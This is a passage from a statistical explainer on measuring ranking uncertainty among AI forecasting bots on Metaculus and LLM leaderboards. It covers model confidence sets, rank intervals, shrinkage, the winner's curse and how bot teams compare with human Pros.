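Testing round after round might seem to bring back the problem of multiple testing. Hansen and colleagues prove that it does not. With enough questions, the procedure removes a worse bot whenever one is left in the set, so the best bots are in danger only once they are alone together. At that point they really are equal, and the test wrongly rejects equality at most 5% of the time. If it doesn't reject, the procedure ends. In symbols, if $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the group of truly best bots (usually just one) and $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ is the model confidence set,

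$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P(\mathcal{M}^* \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) \geq 0.95$$

The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large number of questions $n$, and it is approximate for a few hundred questions with fat-tailed scores. The proof also assumes that each bot's true advantage over the others stays constant, which isn't true of bots that change mid-season.

Hansen and colleagues described two versions of the test. The version above compares pairs of entrants, and the other compares each entrant with the average of the set. Niels Aka later found that a programming error had affected some of the original simulations and a study of inflation forecasts. *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"* (Hansen, Nason and Lunde, 2014) reports the rerun results and recommends comparing pairs, because this gives smaller sets that still contain the best model as often as intended.

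With 173 bots, the first round alone compares 14,878 pairs, and the resampling repeats every comparison many times. *A fast algorithm for finding the confidence set* (Barde, 2015) reduces the work by reversing the process. Its algorithm starts with two models and adds the rest one at a time, updating the rankings and p-values as it goes.

### What it means to be in the set

The size of the set depends on the number of questions as well as the bots' averages. In the example, two of the four bots remain possible winners. If the bots had the same averages after only 25 questions, the standard errors would double to 4, $T$ would be 2.5 in round one, and all four bots would stay. After 400 questions, the standard errors would be 1, and B would also drop out, leaving only A.

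Hansen and colleagues saw this in a study of American interest rates. They compared 25 equations for the rate that the Federal Reserve sets, using quarterly data from 1979 to 2006. The confidence sets excluded every equation that ignored the previous quarter's rate, but little else. They kept an equation that used only the previous rate, along with others that added inflation and measures of economic activity. Hansen and colleagues regard large sets like this as a strength, because the data did not separate the equations.

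Being in the set is therefore weak evidence that a bot is good, because it means only that the scores have not shown the bot to be worse than any other member. A bot with erratic scores is especially hard to remove. If D's differences from the other bots had a standard error of 6, its 10-point deficit to A would be only 1.7 standard errors, and D would stay in the set. The observed leader always stays, since it doesn't trail any other bot. The set includes only bots that entered, so there would be a set even if every entrant were bad.

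Exclusion from a 95% set is much more informative than inclusion, because an excluded bot trails another entrant by more than luck would easily explain, after correction for all the comparisons.

A model confidence set can differ greatly from the list of bots whose intervals overlap the winner's. Suppose each bot's scores in the example have a standard deviation of 32, similar to GreeneiBot2's. The 95% intervals are then about 11.7 to 24.3 for A and 1.7 to 14.3 for D. These overlap, so comparing intervals would keep all four bots. The model confidence set procedure removes C and D, because the bots' scores have a correlation of 0.8 (derived) and most of the noise cancels in the differences between them.

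Comparing every bot with the leader in an ordinary paired test, without correcting for multiple comparisons, would often rule out bots that are as good as the leader. Among ten equally good bots, there is about a 63% chance that at least one pair differs significantly at the 5% level (derived).

### Which places could a bot really hold?

A model confidence set covers only which entrants could be the best. A developer whose bot finished eighth may want to know whether its true rank could be third or thirtieth. A *rank interval* gives the range of true ranks consistent with the data.

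Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm published a widely used version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024 and applied it to rankings of neighbourhoods by social mobility and of countries by pupils' test results. *csranks* (2024) describes a software package that computes their intervals and could also be used for hospital waiting times.

The basic idea is to count. If three bots are significantly better than yours, its true place is fourth or lower. If 100 of the 173 are significantly worse, its true place is 73rd or higher. In general, for a field of $M$ entrants, the interval runs from

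$$1 + (\text{number significantly better}) \quad\text{to}\quad M - (\text{number significantly worse})$$

The tests need a correction, because any one of them could wrongly shorten the interval. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) applies Holm's method to each entrant's tests against all the others, with half of the 5% for testing who is better and half for testing who is worse. The table applies this method to the four invented bots. Its last column uses a stricter correction that covers all twelve one-sided comparisons together.

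| Bot | Average score | In the 95% confidence set? | Places, each interval 95% reliable | Places, all four intervals 95% reliable together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | Yes | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 16 | Yes | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 13 | No | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 8 | No | 4 | 3 to 4 |

The narrower intervals suit a developer who cares about one bot, chosen in advance. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that these intervals do not support choosing an entrant after seeing the ranking. Someone who picks the winner and then looks up its interval needs the wider ones.

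Rank intervals made by resampling the questions and re-ranking the entrants each time can miss the true ranks too often. Neuhof and Benjamini tested this method on simulated leaderboards of 10 or 30 models. When some models were equally good, the resampled intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on statistical tests. If ten bots are exactly equal, each could be listed anywhere from first to tenth, but a bot that happened to come first will rarely come last in a resample, so its interval will be too short.

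### Rank intervals on language-model leaderboards

Several 2026 studies applied rank intervals to language models. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers treated as an independent piece of evidence.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They asked every model 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, with 100 different wordings of the prompt for each question, which gave 570,000 graded answers per model. When they counted each answer as independent, every model's interval of possible ranks shrank to a single rank.

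They then averaged each model's scores within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the data points. The models' overall averages stayed the same, but the intervals now overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth. The ranking of models varied a lot between subjects. This analysis shows how well the ranking would hold up on new subjects, which is usually what a reader wants to know. The earlier complete ranking applied only to those questions and prompts.

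The wording of the prompt mattered much less. When the researchers treated the 100 wordings as the sample, the intervals were again narrow, and they stayed narrow with only 57. Within single subjects, the researchers could separate the models into several groups in clinical knowledge but found almost no differences in virology.

In a forecasting tournament, a group of questions that depend on the same events is the closest equivalent of a subject. Ignoring these groups would also make the rank intervals misleadingly narrow.

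Even the complete ranking may not matter in practice, because the models in the middle had very similar accuracy and only the huge number of answers made it possible to rank them. The study suggests setting a margin, as in an equivalence test, and counting one model as better than another only if its accuracy is higher by more than, say, two percentage points.

In their other study, Neuhof and Benjamini used 44 models and 51 datasets from TabArena, which ranks machine-learning methods on data tables, to predict where each model would place on a new dataset. For their main chart they allowed a 5% error rate within datasets and 50% across them, so an interval is only guaranteed to contain a model's place on a new dataset at least 45% of the time (derived). The intervals show roughly the middle of a model's range and are not comparable to the usual 95% intervals.

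In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) used about 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. In an example with five models, they let each model's rating vary with prompt length. The intervals for the two models they charted, GPT-4-1106 and Vicuna-7b, were narrow for short prompts and widened as prompts grew longer. Beyond a certain length, the votes no longer supported any order among several of the models. A bot's place could similarly depend on the type of question, although a season has far fewer questions than Arena has votes.

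Like the model confidence set, this method starts from the differences between entrants and not from a separate interval around each one's score.

### Checking the standings as questions resolve

Like an ordinary p-value, these methods are valid only if the results are checked once, at a time chosen in advance. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and recomputed their rank intervals 200 times as results came in. The intervals included at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, when the intended limit was 5%.

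The betting method for comparing two forecasters at any time also works for a whole field of entrants. Arnold and colleagues use it to build a *sequential model confidence set*, which an analyst can update after every question. The chance that the set *ever* leaves out a best forecaster is at most 5%.

If the forecasters change, the analyst has to decide what "best" means. Under the loosest definition that Arnold and colleagues consider, the best forecaster is the one with the best average so far, who may not be the same throughout. One of their simulations has a forecaster who gets worse, one who gets better and one who stays the same. The declining forecaster has the best average for the first 153 rounds, the steady one from then until about round 550, and the improving one after that. A set based on this definition can readmit a forecaster it once excluded, as happened with their forecasts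 of wind gusts. This definition would suit bots whose developers keep upgrading them.

Khosravi and Huo extend the idea from first place to the whole ranking. Their method starts with every possible order of the entrants, including ties, and discards an order once the evidence against it is strong enough. Any claim that holds in all the remaining orders is a valid conclusion. Three entrants have 13 possible orders, but eight have 545,835, so larger fields need a shortcut.

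The method can also sort entrants into tiers. If the data show that two bots are better than D but don't distinguish those two from each other or from C, then all three are in the first tier and D is in the second. An organiser could publish these tiers instead of exact ranks.

Khosravi and Huo report that a single planned look halfway through finds about as many differences as the strongest ordinary method. Larger fields require more questions, though. In the betting method, one comparison has enough evidence when an imaginary dollar grows to $20. A simple correction for every ordered pair raises that target to $1,800 for ten bots and about $595,000 for 173. Because the money grows exponentially, reaching these targets takes roughly 2.5 and 4.4 times as many questions as a single comparison (derived).

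Such methods seem to suit ForecastBench because it has no final day, but it does not meet all of Khosravi and Huo's conditions. They require a list of entrants fixed in advance, and ForecastBench admits new ones in every round. Their guarantee also assumes that questions arrive in random order or are independent draws from one source, which is doubtful for events that unfold over time. ForecastBench does meet their requirement that scores have fixed limits, since it uses Brier scores.

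### The Spring 2026 top ten

A model confidence set could test Metaculus's conclusion that none of its top ten bots was clearly ahead of the others. Computing one requires every bot's score on every question, because the result depends on how strongly the bots' scores are correlated. The leaderboard gives only each bot's average and interval.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It applies the five steps above to the ten published averages, using the standard errors implied by their intervals and assuming bell-curve errors and the same correlation between every pair of averages. The results (all derived) illustrate what a confidence set might look like and are not estimates of the real one.

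| Assumed correlation | Bots still in contention |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | All ten |
| 0.8 | GreeneiBot2, Preseen-Atlas, SynapseSeer, manticAI, Preseen-Chestnut, CumulativeBot |
| 0.9 | GreeneiBot2, Preseen-Atlas, SynapseSeer, Preseen-Chestnut, CumulativeBot |

All ten bots remain in the set if the correlation is below about 0.58. At a correlation of 0.5, GreeneiBot2's lead of 5.7 points over ninth-placed mmBot is 2.9 standard errors, which would be significant in an ordinary paired test. But the critical value for ten bots is 3.16, so mmBot stays in the set.

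At 0.9, the procedure eliminates manticAI but keeps CumulativeBot, although both averaged 16.0. CumulativeBot answered fewer questions, so its average is too uncertain to rule it out.

Metaculus's conclusion therefore holds for the top of the table. GreeneiBot2, Preseen-Atlas and three other bots could still be the best at every correlation in the table. The conclusion is less secure for the lower half of the ten, because bots that search the same news and use similar language models could well have a correlation of 0.8, which would rule out four of the ten.

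The set of bots that could still be the best might also include some from outside the top ten. A full analysis would start with all 173 bots, including accurate ones that finished lower because they answered few questions. The bot futuresearch, which skipped most of the questions, would be particularly hard to rule out.

The standard procedure needs a score from every bot on every question, so the analyst must decide how to handle gaps like these. Counting a skipped question as 0, as Metaculus does in its totals, would produce the set of bots that might be best at forecasting and participating combined. Comparing each pair of bots only on the questions both answered would come closer to measuring accuracy alone, but the comparisons would use different sets of questions.

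## How far should a winner's score be marked down?

GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 points per question in Spring 2026. That average includes luck, and because of the winner's curse, the bot's true score is probably lower. The correction should be small if the entrants differ a lot in skill, because the winner is then probably very good. If they are nearly equal in skill, almost all of its lead is luck.

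### Reliability and shrinkage

Statisticians describe this with *reliability*, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true scores across the field, and $s^2$ is the noise variance, the square of an entrant's standard error. The best estimate of the entrant's true score then lies between its observed score $x$ and the field's mean $m$:

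$$\text{estimate} = m + r\,(x - m)$$

If the field averages 0 and the reliability is 0.8, observed scores of 15 and −15 become 12 and −12. This correction, called *shrinkage*, accounts for regression to the mean. It gives the best estimate if true scores and errors both follow bell curves. An entrant who answered few questions has a larger standard error and so a lower reliability, which moves its score further toward the average.

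An analyst can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed averages. This approach is called *empirical Bayes* because the field's own results supply the starting assumption about each member.

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that a form of shrinkage works whatever the true scores are. A later version pulls $k$ averages towards their own mean $\bar x$:

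$$\text{estimate}_i = \bar{x} + \left(1 - \frac{(k-3)\,s^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}\right)(x_i - \bar{x})$$

With four or more averages that have equal, independent errors, these estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages.

*Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (Efron and Morris, 1977) applies shrinkage to 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 times at bat in 1970 to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. The formula kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from the group's mean, and its total squared error was 0.022, compared with 0.077 for the raw averages. It cut Roberto Clemente's group-leading .400 to .294, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. The guarantee of lower error applies to the group's total, so shrinkage can still overcorrect an exceptional member.

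### The Spring 2026 top ten

The top ten averages in the Spring 2026 table have a variance of 4.6 and an average squared standard error of 5.4, so luck alone could produce the whole spread among them. The empirical Bayes estimate of $\tau^2$ is below zero, so an analyst would set it to zero and give all ten bots the group's mean, 15.9. The James–Stein formula keeps 9% of each bot's distance from that mean, which puts GreeneiBot2 at 16.2 (all derived).

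The same thing happens in two other groups of leading bots: the twelve best Metac Bots of Spring 2026, which Metaculus scored only against other Metac Bots, and the top ten bots of Q4 2024, from *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* (Molly and Liptay, 2025). All figures in the table are derived.

| Group | Variance of the averages | Average squared standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026, top ten of 173 bots | 4.6 | 5.4 |
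| Spring 2026, top twelve of 65 Metac Bots | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Q4 2024, top ten of 44 bots | 6.7 | 8.2 |

The bots in each group may still differ in skill. Each group includes only high scorers, which narrows the spread of scores. In a bell-curve field of 173 with a reliability of 0.9, the top ten bots' averages would have a variance of only about 8, and subtracting the noise would suggest a reliability of about 0.3 within that group (both figures derived). Reliability depends on the group being compared, so a tournament can be good at separating strong bots from weak ones but poor at ordering the strong ones.

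The standard errors also include luck that raises or lowers all ten bots together, which adds nothing to the spread among them. If the bots' errors had a correlation of 0.5, noise would explain only 2.8 of the 4.6, and the reliability within the ten would be about 0.4. At a correlation of 0.8, the reliability would be about 0.74 (all derived).

A variance calculated from ten numbers is also very imprecise. Even if the errors are independent, the data are compatible with a reliability of up to about 0.65 (derived). The ten bots answered between 228 and 297 questions each, so a single standard error for the group is only an approximation.

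The ten bots were probably luckier than average as a group, and shrinking towards 15.9 doesn't correct for that. Correcting for it requires shrinking towards the mean of the whole field, which is about 0 for peer scores.

Metaculus's analysis gives exact averages for only the top ten bots, so the spread of true scores across all 173 is an assumption. A standard deviation of 7 is reasonable, because if scores followed a bell curve with that spread, the top score would typically be about 20. A standard deviation of 4 is deliberately low, since it would produce a top score of 18.9 less than 1% of the time. The last three columns are derived.

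| Bot | Observed average | Standard error | Estimate if true scores have SD 7 | Estimate if true scores have SD 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 2.4 | 16.3 | 13.4 |
| SynapseSeer | 16.9 | 2.3 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| manticAI | 16.0 | 2.2 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 18.3 | 3.2 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| cassi | 14.2 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| pgodzinai | 13.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
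| CumulativeBot | 16.0 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| mmBot | 13.2 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| jonahSingerbot | 13.9 | 2.4 | 12.5 | 10.3 |

GreeneiBot2 therefore loses between 1.3 and 3.4 points, with the more plausible spread giving the smaller loss. Its lead over Preseen-Atlas grows from 0.65 to 1.3 points because its scores were steadier.

The real field probably does not follow a bell curve. It includes very weak bots that make the spread look large, while the serious competitors may be much closer together. Shrinking GreeneiBot2's score towards those of the serious competitors would usually lower it more than the column for 7 suggests.

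A tournament could also rank bots by their shrunken average scores instead of the sum of their scores. A bot with 51 questions, like futuresearch, has a standard error of about 4.5, so an average of 18 would shrink to about 12.7 if the standard deviation of skill across bots is 7 (derived). A lucky short run would no longer put a bot in the top five, and a good bot that missed a week would lose much less than it does under the sum.

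### Intervals for a winner

An ordinary 95% interval is too optimistic for a bot chosen because it won. Among ten equally good bots with independent errors, the winner's ordinary interval contains its true score only about 78% of the time (derived). A shrunken estimate needs no further correction for the bot having won, provided the assumed spread of true scores is right. Analysts who don't want to assume a spread can use a method from *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024).

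Their *conditional* method finds the true scores compatible with the winner's result, given that it won. Suppose bot A averages 18 and bot B averages 16, each with an independent standard error of 2. With B at 16, A could only have won by scoring above 16, so the method compares A's 18 with a bell curve cut off below 16. For each candidate true score, it calculates the chance that a winning A would score 18 or less. The estimate is 17.4, the candidate that makes this chance 50%. The interval runs from 10.1 to 21.9 and contains the candidates that keep the chance between 2.5% and 97.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other runners-up (all derived).

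| B's average | Estimate for A | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.0 | 14.1 to 21.9 | 14.1 to 21.9 | 14.0 to 22.0 |
| 16 | 17.4 | 14.1 to 21.9 | 10.1 to 21.9 | 12.2 to 22.0 |
| 17.4 | 13.8 | 14.1 to 21.9 | −6.7 to 21.3 | 12.0 to 21.4 |

A clear winner's score needs no correction. After a close finish, the conditional method is almost useless. With B at 17.4, it estimates A's true score as 13.8, well below either bot's observed average, and its interval extends down to −6.7. The estimate is *median-unbiased*, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low, but it can be far off in any one case.

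The *hybrid* method fixes the worst of this. It first puts an interval around each bot's average, wide enough that there is a 99.5% chance that all the intervals contain the true scores. It then applies the conditional method inside the winner's interval, at a slightly stricter error rate to keep the total error within 5%. The lower limit in the last row becomes 12.0.

Spring 2026 looks most like the last row, since the runner-up was only 0.65 points behind. A simpler and more cautious option is to make the bots' intervals wide enough to cover all 173 true scores at once. GreeneiBot2's interval then runs from about 12.1 to 25.7 (derived, assuming independent errors), which is still far above the field's average.

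### Do the same bots do well on new questions?

All these corrections rest on assumptions about noise. A more direct test is to score the leaders on questions that weren't used to choose them. If entrants' true scores stay the same, the correlation between their scores on two equally long sets of questions equals the reliability, because skill is all that the two sets of scores have in common.

The Spring 2026 season contains such a test. Metaculus picked its bot team by scores on 198 questions that the Pros did not answer, and separately ranked all the bots and Pros on the 99 that the Pros did answer. The Pros' presence lowers every bot's peer score on the 99 questions by about 1.3 points (derived), so the averages from the two sets are not on the same scale, but the order of the bots hardly changes.

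Six of the ten best bots on the 198 questions were also among the ten best bots on the other 99. If places had been random, the expected overlap would be 0.6 bots (derived). GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came first and second among the bots both times, which is some evidence that their lead was more than luck.

The rankings below them changed a lot. manticAI was third on the first set and ninth among the bots on the second. pgodzinai and laertes, sixth and seventh on the first set, dropped out of the top ten on the second, and cassi rose from outside the top ten to fourth. The number of questions a bot answered also affected its rank. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 on the 71 shared questions it answered, higher than GreeneiBot2's 20.5 on 94, but finished fifth among the bots by total score.

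Comparing seasons covers a longer period. The table counts only outside developers' bots, using the top tens on bot-only questions in Q4 2024, Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. The last column is derived by assuming that every bot in the earlier top ten entered again and that places were random.

| Earlier season | Later season | Outside bots in the earlier top ten | Back in the later top ten | Expected by chance |
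|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | Q2 2025 | 8 | 2 (pgodzinai, manticAI) | 1.0 |
| Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | 7 | 3 (pgodzinai, manticAI, CumulativeBot) | 0.6 |
| Q4 2024 | Spring 2026 | 8 | 3 (pgodzinai, manticAI, GreeneiBot2) | 0.7 |

The Q4 2024 list also has a bot called Cassie, which may be the same entrant as Spring 2026's cassi. If it is, the table would not change, because cassi reached the Spring 2026 top ten only on the full set of questions, not on the bot-only ones.

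Metaculus's official Q4 2024 standings give a similar result. The top five were pgodzinai, MWG, GreeneiBot2, manticAI and histerio, and three of them finished in the top ten of Spring 2026. If all five had entered that tournament and places among its 111 outside bots had been random, the chance of at least three finishing in the top ten would be about 0.5% (derived). MWG and histerio had also come second and third in Q3 2024, among the 55 bots counted in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024).

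First place has been less stable. A different bot won each of Q4 2024, Q1 2025, Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. Panshul42, which won Q2 2025, was not in the Spring 2026 top ten, although it was eighth among the bots on the 99 questions shared with the Pros.

Pgodzinai had looked like an unusually clear winner in Q4 2024. It averaged 13.2, while the next-highest average in the top ten was 8.8. Its maker, the software engineer Phil Godzin, credited much of its lead to having a language model group related questions and forecast them together, which kept the answers consistent. Other bots often gave the options of a single multiple-choice question probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Godzin expected to lose this advantage in Q1 2025, when Metaculus began asking such questions in a format that forces the probabilities to add up to 100%. He also told Metaculus that luck might have helped.

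In Spring 2026 pgodzinai averaged 13.5 and finished seventh. An almost identical score had won the earlier season by a wide margin, but peer scores earned against different competitors are not comparable. Some of the bot's lead in 2024 may also have been real skill at a task that disappeared when the format changed. Shrinkage cannot correct for that, because it assumes the next questions will be similar.

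Some of the same names also do well in the Metaculus Cup, where questions stay open longer and most rivals are human. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the Summer 2026 standings on 20 August, before the season ended, with laertes first, cassi fourth and manticAI fifth.

### Is it the bot that lasts, or its maker?

A bot that returns under the same name may have changed. Of the 13 Q4 2024 winners who answered Metaculus's survey, only one had kept their bot the same since Q3. Godzin's winning bot combined forecasts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Spring 2026, the ten highest-placed makers who answered the survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in the final forecast. manticAI used OpenAI's o3-mini in Q1 2025, and *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reports that its makers planned to replace it with their own models.

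Developers who keep upgrading could therefore stay near the top even if no single version of their bot was much better than its rivals. The Metac Bots offer a rough check, because Metaculus keeps each bot's model and most of its set-up the same. The bot running GPT-4o placed 4th of 55, 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in four consecutive seasons, all in under a year.

Metaculus gives reasons to be cautious about this comparison. OpenAI changed GPT-4o slightly over that time, and Metaculus changed the bot's news source and parts of its prompt. Ranks also depend on who enters, because a late entrant starts mid-table with a score of 0. Another Metac Bot, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked 13th of 55, then 42nd of 44, 34th of 45 and 54th of 96, which is too erratic to show a trend.

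A fixed bot does not always drop that quickly, though. Metaculus entered one running Gemini 2.5 Pro in two consecutive Metaculus Cups, and it placed 37th of 551 and then 23rd of 539. Its consistently high rank comes partly from answering most of the questions, while many people answer only a few. Among entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, it placed 37th of 51 and 23rd of 42.

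The returns are therefore good evidence that some makers are consistently better than others, through skill, effort or spending, but much weaker evidence about any one version of a bot. Someone predicting a winner's score next season should shrink its current score, then lower it further if its maker has stopped working on it.

MWG and histerio may have dropped out of the top ten because their luck ended, because rivals overtook them or because their makers stopped competing. One maker who answered the Q1 2025 survey wrote that they were quitting after nine months, having found that a simple call to a leading model did better than their own system.

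### Superforecasters from year to year

Human forecasters have been studied for longer. The Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, over four seasons of about nine months each. The top 2% of forecasters in each group became superforecasters for the next season.

Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the correlation between a forecaster's results in consecutive years was about 0.65. If skill did not change between years, this is also the reliability of one year's results. A forecaster two standard deviations above average in one year would be expected to be 1.3 standard deviations above average in the next. They also report that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

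These two figures are hard to reconcile. If results followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay there the next year (derived). One likely reason for the difference is that superforecasters' conditions changed after their promotion. Most worked in teams with other superforecasters, where they could share information, and the project invited them to workshops. As with the bots, part of what looks like lasting skill may be later improvement.

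Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, help separate the two. They compared groups of superforecasters, chosen by their results in the first three seasons, with much larger groups of other forecasters on 136 new questions in the fourth. Some groups gave probabilities in teams, and others traded individually in a play-money prediction market. The Brier scores range from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

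| Method | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team forecasts, combined | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) | 23% |
| Prediction market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) | 20% |

Across both methods, superforecasters scored better by 0.045, with a standard error of 0.010, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Teamwork cannot explain the whole advantage, because the advantage was almost as large in the market, where people worked alone. Who made the forecasts mattered more than how the researchers combined them. A plain average of the superforecasters' team forecasts scored 15% better than the most sophisticated combination of the larger group's.

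The comparison still does not measure persistence alone, because 62% of the other forecasters had joined in the fourth season and so had less experience than the superforecasters. But the superforecasters' skill did carry over to a different format. In the third season, those who had qualified by making money in the market forecast about as accurately in the elite teams as those who had qualified by giving probabilities.

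## Have bots caught up with the best human forecasters?

Superforecasters stay accurate for years, so it is hard for a bot to match forecasters that good. Metaculus tests this by comparing a team of leading bots with a team of Pros on the same questions. In the first four comparisons, from 2024 to mid-2025, the Pros led by 9 to 20 points per question. In Spring and Summer 2026 their lead was too small to tell apart from luck. Individual Pros still outscore almost every individual bot.

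### One team against another

Each week in Spring 2026, Metaculus drew a random sample of the upcoming bot questions and put them to the Pros as well. Leaving out annulled questions, this produced 99 shared questions and 198 that only the bots answered. The comparison then had four steps:

1. Rank the bots by the sum of their spot peer scores on the 198 bot-only questions.
2. Put the top ten in the bot team. These were GreeneiBot2, Preseen-Atlas, manticAI, SynapseSeer, CumulativeBot, pgodzinai, laertes, Preseen-Chestnut, mmBot and nostreambot.
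3. Combine the ten forecasts on each shared question into one, and do the same for the ten Pros. A yes-or-no question gets the median forecast. A multiple-choice question gets the median for each option, rescaled to add up to 100%. A numeric question gets the average of the ten probability curves.
4. Compute the head-to-head score between the two combined forecasts on each shared question, and run one paired t-test on the results.

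This design, which Metaculus proposed in *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (2024), avoids both multiple testing and the winner's curse. If Metaculus had picked the ten bots by their scores on the shared questions, each member's average would have overstated its true score by about 2.7 points (derived, assuming true scores have a standard deviation of 7). That overstatement is twice the gap that Metaculus measured, and some of it would have carried over into the team's forecasts. Luck on the bot-only questions can still put the wrong bots in the team.

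The bots made their forecasts in the last ninety minutes of the Pros' three-day forecasting window, so they could use news that a Pro who answered on the first day and never updated would have missed.

### Six seasons

The table gives the bot team's average score against the Pros in each comparison. Negative scores mean the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bots in the team | Score per question | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
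|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | −6.6 to 6.1 (derived) | 0.935 |

The Spring p-value is double the one-sided figure that Metaculus published. The Summer interval uses a standard error of about 3.2 points, calculated from the published lead and p-value. Working backwards from the p-value of 0.784 that Wilson reports for the change between the two 2026 seasons gives nearly the same standard error, 3.1 points.

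The early seasons are not strictly comparable. The selection method used in 2024 chose nine bots in one season and only one, pgodzinai, in the next. Wilson and Bash also report that numeric and multiple-choice questions were added in Q1 2025. Metaculus notes that the Pros tend to lead by more on those types, which may partly explain why the gap seemed to widen that year.

The gap may not have widened. Metaculus points out that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout the first four seasons. The weighted average of the four results is −14.9, and a test of whether they differ by more than chance gives a p-value of about 0.3 (both derived).

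The Pros' advantage in 2024 came partly from making more consistent forecasts. Liptay looked at cases where an event A could happen in exactly two ways, B or C, so the probabilities of B and C should add up to the probability of A. The Pros' median forecasts for B and C added up to 1.02 times their forecast for A, and the bot team's added up to 1.24 times. By the following season the top bot and the Pros were both well calibrated. According to Metaculus, the Pros were more accurate because they were better at *discrimination*, meaning they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't.

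### The gain of 2026

Between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, the bot team's score rose by 18.8 points. The two seasons used different questions, so their errors are independent and the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{4.3^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 4.7$$

The rise is four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce (derived).

Q2 2025 was the bots' worst season, and some of that was probably bad luck, so measuring from it likely exaggerates their recovery. Measured from the average of all four earlier seasons, the gain is 13.7 points. That is still more than four standard errors (derived), because the average is more precise than any one season's result.

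The other reason, a change in the mix of question types, explains little of the bots' improvement. In Q2 2025 they scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. With the Spring 2026 mix, those scores would have averaged about −18.7 instead of −20.0 (derived). The bots gained on every type, by 12 points on yes-or-no questions and by more than 25 on each of the others.

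Head-to-head scores are relative, so the gap would also narrow if the Pro team were weaker or the questions more predictable, but neither is likely to explain a gain this large. Metaculus ran a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but the series has no Pro comparison for it, so it is unclear whether the bots improved suddenly or in steps.

The score rose by another point from Spring to Summer 2026. The 95% interval for that change is about −6 to 8 (derived), so the bots may have improved a lot, stayed the same or got worse.

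### How large a Pro lead is still possible?

The Pros have finished ahead in all six comparisons, but their last two leads were very small. Two equally skilled teams would produce two Pro wins in a row a quarter of the time, so the streak is hardly evidence about which side is better in 2026.

The two teams pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points in Spring 2026 but fail it in the noisier Summer season. Combining the seasons gives an average of −1.0, and the smallest margin that passes is then about 3.6 points (both derived). The combined figure assumes the two bot teams had the same true score, although their makers could change them at any time.

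In Spring 2026, the best Pro averaged 25.3 on the shared questions and the ninth-best averaged 20.6. An equivalence margin of 5 points would therefore treat a gap spanning nearly the whole range of Pro scores as too small to matter, although some of that range is luck. A margin of 2 would be more convincing. If the teams were exactly equal and the scores as steady as in Spring, establishing equivalence at that margin would take about 700 shared questions, or seven seasons (derived).

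### What combining forecasts does

The team comparison is about groups of ten, and grouping helps both sides. Suppose three bots give a question 50%, 70% and 90%, and their combined forecast is 70%. If the answer is Yes, the combined forecast scores 2.8 points better than the three bots do on average. If the answer is No, it scores 19.6 points better (derived). This always happens when the combined forecast is the plain average, because the logarithm curves downward:

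$$\ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\right) \geq \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$$

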